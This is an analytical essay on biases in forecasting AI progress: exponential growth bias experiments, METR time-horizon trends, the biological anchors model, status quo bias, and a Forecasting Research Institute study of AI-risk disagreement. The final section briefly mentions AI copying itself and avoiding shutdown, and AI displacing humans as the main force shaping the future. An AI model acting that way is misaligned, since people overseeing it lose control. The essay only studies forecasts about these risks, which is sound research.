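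Asking about time helped less when the disease grew more slowly, at 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days. Students who saw the growth rate as a percentage gave a median answer of 90 days to "how long until a million?", and over half of them overestimated the time. Students who saw the doubling time gave a median answer of 80 days, which is correct.

Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. In the groups that estimated numbers of people, 83% of those who saw the percentage and 91% of those who saw the doubling time thought most other participants had guessed too low. They were right, but most of them had guessed too low as well.

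They also underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease. Among the students who saw percentages, the median guess was that cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day would prevent 8,600 infections in 30 days, when it would prevent about 986,000. When Schonger and Sele asked instead how much time the country would gain before reaching a million infections, the median answer was 60 days among students who saw percentages and 50 days, the correct answer, among those who saw doubling times.

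Other researchers tried to teach people to judge exponential growth better. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the same month. In one, they asked participants for the number of American cases on each of the past five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46% on average, even though it had already happened and been widely reported. In the next study, the researchers briefly warned participants that people forget the acceleration and told them that cases were doubling every three days, which partly corrected the error.

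In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them had to estimate it in three-day steps, one doubling at a time. Their final estimates were on average 2.7 times as high as those of the people who gave a single answer. So knowing the doubling time is not enough if people don't work through the doublings. Going year by year made no difference in the 1970s experiments, but there people had to infer the growth rate themselves, and applying a wrong multiplier repeatedly doesn't correct it.

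Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German students, after months of news about doubling times. The step-by-step group again gave higher estimates, 2.4 times those of the others. The researchers also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10–15% of the participants hadn't read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Because the scale ran up to very large numbers, random clicks would raise the average estimate and make the participants seem better at judging exponential growth than they were.

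The German version also gave very direct help. Jäckle and Ettensperger told the students that the easiest method was to double the number every three days and gave them spaces to write down each result. Most people can manage five doublings when someone lays out the calculation, but they may not think of doing it unprompted for a trend that nobody has described to them as doubling.

### Unaware and unaccepting

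Meikle and Bonner (2024) apply this research to AI in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. They argue that people are unable to see how far AI will go because of exponential growth bias, and unwilling to see it because of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence unevenly to reach the conclusion one would like to be true.

The first of its two online experiments had 161 American participants, with an average age of 38. Meikle defined intelligence for them as the ability to accomplish complex goals, then asked them to imagine the world in 20 years and rate how positive they felt about it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They answered four versions of this question in random order. One described no particular change, another supposed that AI had become as intelligent as humans, and a third supposed that it had become more intelligent than humans. Meikle expected people not to feel positive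 about AI surpassing them, and he presents the experiment as evidence of how negatively they feel about it.

That is why people might want to believe that AI will progress slowly, but it isn't evidence that they do believe it, because someone can dread a future and still expect it. Both of the paper's main findings therefore depend on the second experiment, which had 151 participants. Meikle found that people tended to underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias, and that they rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. The abstract doesn't include effect sizes for either finding.

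Meikle strengthened the experiments by registering his hypotheses in advance and making his data public. Asking people for their own growth rate was also clever, since someone who rejects the result can't object that the experimenter chose the wrong rate. But 151 Americans recruited online are a small sample, and the task differs from making a forecast. A person can name a growth rate for AI without having thought about it before, and may reasonably reject that rate after seeing what it implies.

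Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), describes six earlier studies, with between 213 and 909 participants, that test the same ideas as the 2024 experiments. These studies make it easier to judge how strong such effects might be.

In a clean test of exponential growth bias, Meikle asked 455 people to imagine a bank account with one dollar in it and to guess, without calculating, how much it would hold after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one growth rate.

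| Annual growth | Guessed too low for 20 years | Guessed too low for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 92% | 95% |

At 10% annual growth, an account that starts with $1 would hold $6.73 after 20 years. The median error was $3.73, exactly the error of someone who added ten cents a year and answered $3. After 40 years the account would hold about $45, but the median error corresponds to an answer of $12. People's forecasts fell further behind the longer the period, as we would expect if the bias is the cause.

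Two other studies in the dissertation asked about AI itself, and their results support different conclusions. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do various tasks, including four that he judged they had already done. The median participant put all four in the future. For example, the median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although an AI had beaten four professionals earlier that year. Meikle takes this as support for exponential growth bias, but a simpler explanation is that people hadn't heard the news, since knowing whether a match has taken place doesn't require extrapolating a curve. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 made the same kind of mistake about poker, and the reason was probably not poor mathematics.

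The other study compared 388 lay people with AI experts who had answered the same questions in earlier surveys. Meikle expected the lay people to give later dates, but they gave earlier ones. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040, and the experts' was 2045. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour's typed conversation, the lay people's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The experts' dates may also be too late, so this doesn't prove that the lay people were right. But it counts against the idea that poor intuition about growth makes the public expect AI late, since the public presumably has poorer intuition than the experts.

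(A small pilot survey did find lay people to be later than an expert. A hundred people gave a median date of 2055 for self-driving cars to cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States, whereas Stuart Russell had told Meikle 2025 or 2030. The first of Russell's dates has passed, and the cars are nowhere near that share.)

The study most similar to the 2024 motivated reasoning experiment had 802 participants. They chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied. For example, a participant who said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

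People agreed slightly less with the conclusion about humans than with the one about chimpanzees. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among those who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Chance alone would rarely produce differences like these, but they are small, and all four averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants still tended to accept the unwelcome conclusion. They may also have had a reason unrelated to their wishes for agreeing less about humans, because a computer has further to go to surpass a human than to surpass a chimpanzee.

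Another prediction was that the two biases would reinforce each other, so that fast growth would make people especially reluctant to accept that the consequences would be bad. In the largest study, with 909 participants, Meikle found no clear sign of this.

Even people who study exponential growth can make mistakes with it. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and puts the doubled penny at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times more.

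### From bank accounts to AI

Most of these participants were students or people who answer online surveys for a few dollars or less. Many of the researchers told them the growth rate, in effect assured them that it would stay the same, and discouraged them from calculating. Someone who forecasts AI seriously can use a spreadsheet, but has to estimate the growth rate and judge whether it will last. Lammers and colleagues note that the bias also appears in people with more mathematical training and in people paid to be accurate. But a forecaster who uses a calculator will get the compounding right, even if her intuition is wrong.

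The bias also causes large errors only over several doublings. Exponential growth and straight-line growth from the same starting rate reach the same value after one doubling. After two, they reach 4 times and 3 times the starting value. It takes five or six doublings for them to differ by a factor of five or more. Many of the AI forecasts that people can already check looked only a year or so ahead.

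Some of those forecasts went wrong for reasons that have little to do with compounding. Scores on the MATH benchmark rose far beyond what forecasters expected, but a score that can't exceed 100% doesn't grow exponentially for long, and nobody had given the forecasters a steady growth rate to apply. The people who underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025 had often expected it to double or triple, which means they were already thinking multiplicatively but used too small a multiplier.

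Time horizons are a better test, because people often describe them as doubling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, when the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. With a doubling every four months, the record would reach about 6 hours by then. Someone who believed in that rate but extrapolated in a straight line would have said 4.5 hours, so straight-line thinking alone can't explain an answer of 3.4. The experts may have compounded correctly but expected a doubling about every seven months. Or they may have started from the four-month trend and accounted for only part of the exponent, as people did in the experiments of the 1970s. We can't tell which happened from the forecast alone, though people who follow AI for a living have probably seen the published growth rates.

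Neither formula can fully explain why the public's forecast was so late. The median member of the public in that survey expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2037. If the horizon doubles only every seven months, it will reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. Someone who extrapolated in a straight line would predict late 2028, and someone who took account of only a fifth of the exponent would predict 2033. To arrive at 2037, people must have started from a much slower growth rate, expected growth to stop, or answered without any trend in mind.

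## Choosing which trend to extend

Specialists who forecast AI can extend a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so poor intuition about compounding should have little effect on their forecasts. Some have still forecast far too little progress, usually because they extended the wrong trend.

### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours.

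In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra writes that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend gave slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She couldn't tell whether growth had recently sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

In February METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to Cotra's median forecast of 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and this one model accounted for 1.3 of them. Her median therefore allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. She called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the actual horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

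She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the raw results. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Cotra understood compounding but changed her mind about how fast the horizon doubles. Her median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling about every 178 days, and her later guess of 100 hours corresponds to a doubling about every 93 days.

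### Three lines through the same points

Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The growth rate of time horizons depended heavily on which years METR included. The table extends each trend to the end of 2026, starting from a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. METR rounds the first doubling time to seven months.

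| Doubling time | Period it describes | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 2.1 | 21 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 3.1 | 42 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 4.5 | 116 hours |

The compound growth is calculated correctly in all three rows, and the last result is more than five times the first. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat simple trend extrapolation, but applying that method here requires first choosing where the trend begins.

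A long period contains more models, so a single unusual one matters less, but it gives weight to systems from 2019 that have little in common with today's. A short period describes current methods better but contains very few models. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, and that uncertainty alone gives projected time horizons from 28 to 68 hours.

The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. Cotra made her forecast while the older suite was in use. Extending that suite's trends gives 27 hours using data since 2023 and 65 hours using data since 2024. Her forecast of 24 hours was therefore close to the first figure and well below the second, though the trend since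 2024 was new and uncertain at the time. A few months before her forecast, Greenblatt (2025) had estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

The starting point was also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to about 12. But an error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true horizon is half the estimate, each later milestone arrives one doubling time later. An error in the growth rate shifts the date further with every doubling.

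The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, including attempts in which the humans failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

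Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of 2023 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, so some of the fast growth since then probably came from crossing this easy stretch. This can't explain all of the growth, because the record on METR's newer suite rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 minutes in November, a doubling time of less than four months, entirely above the easy stretch.

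### Where the measurements run out

It may never be possible to score Cotra's forecast precisely. When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. These limitations make it hard to tell a 24-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

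The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at recent rates.

In November METR published new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the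 evaluations useful. The newest models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

Even with more testing, past trends may not predict how well models will handle long tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long project is easier to split among several people than a one-hour debugging job. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a model that handles two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply after a modest improvement, which earlier doubling times would not have predicted.

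### Has the curve started to bend?

Everything so far assumes that growth stays exponential. Many processes that start out exponential follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens until a turning point and then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to METR's data on 15 leading models. They estimated the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

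Ge and colleagues' sigmoid typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential curve. But the comparison makes the sigmoid look better than it should, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimize the errors in minutes, so the latest models, with horizons of two hours or more, dominated the result. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which give a doubling from 2 minutes to 4 as much weight as one from 1 hour to 2.

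A sigmoid of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the fitted curve implies that horizons would level off near 3.5 hours. Opus 4.5, which was not in the data used for the fit, had an estimated horizon of almost five hours. Its confidence interval included the ceiling, so the excess could still have been noise. That explanation is much less plausible for Opus 4.6, because the lower bound of its interval was 5.3 hours.

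Ge and colleagues also built a more careful model, in which a system's horizon depends on the product of two abilities: the basic ability it acquires from training on large amounts of data, and a later-developed ability to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid. When one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing, so growth looks exponential as long as new breakthroughs arrive. They estimated that basic ability had passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Continued growth therefore depends on researchers finding another improvement as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that whether this will happen can't be determined from the data. They weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

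This second model gave nearly the same predictions as METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026, and both were too low. Extending the record in their data at METR's old rate gives a horizon of under four hours in February 2026, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The people who expected exponential growth to continue at the old rate had therefore underestimated it, as had the people who expected it to stop.

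Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats the paper as one of a series of forecasts that predicted a turning point too soon. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to slow, but both trends continued. The examples are hand-picked, though they include a trend that did level off. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, once jet engines had reached their limits and nobody wanted to pay for something faster.

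METR objects to fitting a sigmoid because the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential before its turning point, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

If we know nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Seven years of rapid progress since 2019 would give even odds of at least seven more, and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the rule needs a starting date. Someone who thinks the current trend began in 2024, when growth sped up, would put the chance of it ending within two years at about 50%. The rule therefore has the same problem as the table of doubling times.

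### Straight lines and other tasks

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the unit used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen roughly in a straight line. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

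The two kinds of measure are compatible. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with roughly every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, it would double about every 130 days. A specialist who extends the index in a straight line therefore makes the same prediction as one who extends time horizons exponentially, and is not mistaking exponential growth for linear growth.

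Naam mainly argues that forecasters have been tracking the wrong tasks. Using internal data from two AI companies, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The usual extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths more than 30 times as long. Some of that gap exists because the companies and METR measure time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

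Other parts of OpenAI's data show faster improvement. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so by this measure the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The comparison is rough because staff may have changed what they gave the agents as the models improved.

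Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the opposite mistake about tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now thinks the factor is about 20. On such tasks a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. He had underestimated how much this would help. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be faster.

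A trend's rate can change while people are extrapolating it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

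Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that growth in the earlier comparison period might have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, part of the acceleration again depends on the starting point chosen for the trend.

### A date twenty years late

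The mistakes described so far were in forecasts that looked a year or two ahead. A wrong growth rate causes much larger errors over decades, as it did in Cotra's best-known forecast, the "biological anchors" model of 2020.

The model estimates when AI developers will have enough computing power to train artificial general intelligence. Cotra made several guesses at how much they would need, some based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow. This is the computation available for training, adjusted for algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same result from less computation). Her estimates centred on the 2050s.

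Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

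A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of trend matters. Suppose that growth was constant and that developers in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute than they had, which is roughly the gap in the model.

| Assumption | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's inputs | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Same, with algorithms improving 1.7 times a year | 4.7 times | 18 |
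| Same, with algorithms improving 3 times a year | 8.3 times | 13 |
| All of Epoch AI's later figures | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nearly nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. The full models were more elaborate, but they behaved similarly. Davidson's had a median of 2043, and with Epoch's numbers Crox got 2030. (We don't yet know whether 2030 is right either.)

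Cotra based her low figure mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown (second row), which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She reasonably assumed slower progress than that, because researchers had been working directly on those image benchmarks and nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a system that didn't exist yet. Later research suggested that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on an old, easy one.

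Psychological bias isn't needed to explain this error. Cotra compounded correctly, used the best study she had found and told readers that she had done very little research on this input, less than on any other major part of the model. She also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust it. A general tendency to expect slow change could have influenced that judgement, but the study alone would have put her estimate well below the true rate.

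The weak input was openly acknowledged, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised it for treating quantities such as algorithmic progress as fixed values. Using a range for each would have spread out the dates and made 2030 look less surprising.

### Telling a bias from a wrong growth rate

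To tell whether a forecaster misjudged the compounding or the growth rate, we need to ask for her rate as well as her final number. Suppose she predicts that horizons will increase fourfold over a year. If she says they double every four months, she has misjudged the compounding, because that rate implies an eightfold increase. If she says every six months, her arithmetic is right, and any error is in the rate. Cotra wrote down her reasoning both times, and her numbers followed from her rates. Most surveys of AI timelines ask only for the final number or the date.

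Another clue is whether the same person's errors go in the same direction when the evidence differs. Someone who can't grasp exponential growth should underestimate every exponential trend, but Cotra was nearly right about the growth of spending on AI in the same model in which she was far too low on algorithms. Greenblatt had seen a fairly compelling case for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant eight-hour horizons by August, but progress was slower than that. In early 2026, it was faster than he expected. We would expect errors in both directions from someone estimating an uncertain rate without a consistent bias.

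It also matters what the data supported at the time and how quickly the forecaster responded to new data. In January 2026 a doubling time of 178 days was defensible, if slow, and Cotra dropped it within weeks. Both of the forecasts she missed were too slow, but two forecasts six years apart are too few to establish a habit. A forecaster who kept choosing the slowest available trend after faster ones had repeatedly done better could reasonably be called biased, even if she calculated the compounding correctly every time.

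## Status quo bias, base rates and slow updating

Someone might keep choosing the slowest trend because she expects the world to stay much as it is. People who write about AI often call this expectation status quo bias, but economists introduced the term to describe a preference rather than a forecast.

### Preferring no change and expecting none

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, some students read that they had inherited a large sum of money and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury bills or municipal bonds. Others read instead that they had inherited a portfolio, that much of it was already in one of these four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing.

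The existing investment affected the students' choices, though it should have made no difference. Of the students who inherited money, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who inherited the bonds and 21% of those who inherited something else. The groups were small (only 19 students inherited the bonds), but most of the other decisions showed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if people would otherwise split evenly between two options, making one the status quo raises its share to about 59%. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes a replication with two groups of just over 300 Americans, which strongly supported the effect in three of the four decisions it repeated.

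Nobody asked these students what they expected to happen in the world, and only an expectation can be wrong about how soon something will happen. What people expect can differ from what they want. For example, a translator can want to keep her job exactly as it is and still expect AI to take it within two years.

Another of the 1988 experiments is closer to forecasting, because the students had to give a number. They played a water commissioner who divides scarce water between a town and its farmers. All had the same information about demand, but they read different figures for the town's previous share. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000, so tripling the old figure raised the new one by about 30%. A forecaster who starts from the present and adjusts too little would make a similar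 mistake. But this is only an analogy, since a commissioner, unlike a forecaster, may have good reasons to avoid sudden changes.

In forecasting, status quo bias means assigning too low a probability to large changes. It is hard to identify because expecting little change is often correct.

### Why forecasters start from base rates

Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose we want to know whether a prime minister caught in a scandal will be gone within six months. If prime ministers in similar trouble have left within six months about one time in ten, a superforecaster would start near 10% and then adjust for the details of this scandal, even if newspaper coverage makes 50% tempting. Relying on many past cases makes the forecaster less likely to get carried away by a single vivid story.

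Predicting that things will stay the same works especially well over short periods. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in a large competition that established the superforecasters' record was open for 214 days, or about seven months, and most governments and borders don't change in that time.

Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that "things continue roughly as they were" is a reasonable default for most questions. He also cites a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,000 predictions from 284 political experts, who did worse than simple statistical models that extended recent trends. But Rosenberg and colleagues point to later work in which Tetlock found that experts beat base rates on some questions even 25 years ahead, although they were much less accurate at that range than over two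 years or less.

A base rate is only useful if we can say which past events belong in the class. Take the chance that humans will lose control of AI on a large scale next year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n tries as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This loss of control has never happened, so s is 0. If we count every year since Turing wrote about the problem in 1951 as a try, n is 75 and the chance is 1 in 77. If we count all of the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, the chance is about 1 in 300,000. But perhaps we should count only years in which AI was capable enough to escape human control. If there have been none, the formula gives 1 in 2, which isn't a serious estimate because it rests on no data.

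Base rates also mislead people who count how often a growing quantity has reached a certain level. In February 2025 the longest time horizon that METR had measured was one hour, so no model had ever reached five hours. But the record had been doubling almost twice a year since 2019. A forecaster who instead used that growth rate as her base rate would have expected about two and a half hours by November. The actual record was over five hours, about twice her forecast and about five times a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast did well in the 2022 tournament because many of the quantities in it had no such trend.

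Zucker describes the same mistake in early 2020, when people said there was no reason to panic about COVID-19 because the United States had only ten cases. But some people who sounded calm expected worse. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but wrote more cautiously in public because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. A published forecast of little change may therefore understate how much change the forecaster expects.

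### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the most detailed study of whether people give low estimates of AI risk because they expect slow change. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put that chance above 10%.

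They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. People could permanently lose control of AI without either happening, so the forecasts are not estimates of loss of control.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Average at the start | Average at the end |
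|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' forecasts barely converged, and the debate doesn't seem to explain most of the changes that did occur. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their average fell.

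Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible sources of the disagreement. Some readers of the 2022 results had suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern, or that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The new study provides moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Moderators ran about 35 hour-long calls between opponents, and the sceptics could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. At the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did.

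The lists did not match perfectly. The sceptics' favourite argument was that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive, but the sceptics' summary of their opponents' case omits this reply. If extinction requires five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, with the same odds, the probability of survival is about 3%. Both calculations are correct, but the arithmetic doesn't establish which description fits AI. The sceptics may not have fully absorbed this important argument, but after 80 hours of work, lack of exposure no longer explains such a large gap well.

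The groups may also disagree about catastrophe because they expected different things from AI in the next few years. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI performed at that level in 2025. If this is why they disagree, the two groups should largely agree about catastrophe once they imagine that the same things have happened.

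To test this, the participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that might change people's minds, usually by 2030. They turned the most promising 33 into short forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many other AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes.

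That is good evidence that no single development they considered would settle the argument. Several together might do more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that chance alone would push her current estimate above 0.1%.

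The groups differed much more about the longer term, although both thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

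Of the study's questions, this one comes closest to asking when humans will lose control, although people might also hand over power willingly. The sceptics expected AI to be better than humans at most intellectual work this century, but not to be in charge until about 350 years after it ends. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. If the sceptics' date is too late, they are probably not making the same mistake as forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores, because they expect AI to be very capable long before it is in charge.

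Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that the groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, to at least one of several bad outcomes from AI. The researchers see this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and a broader set of harms. But these forecasts both covered a longer period and included milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low average well-being, so we can't tell which change narrowed the gap. The groups were still far apart on the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die by 2100, which the sceptics put at 1% and the concerned at 32%.

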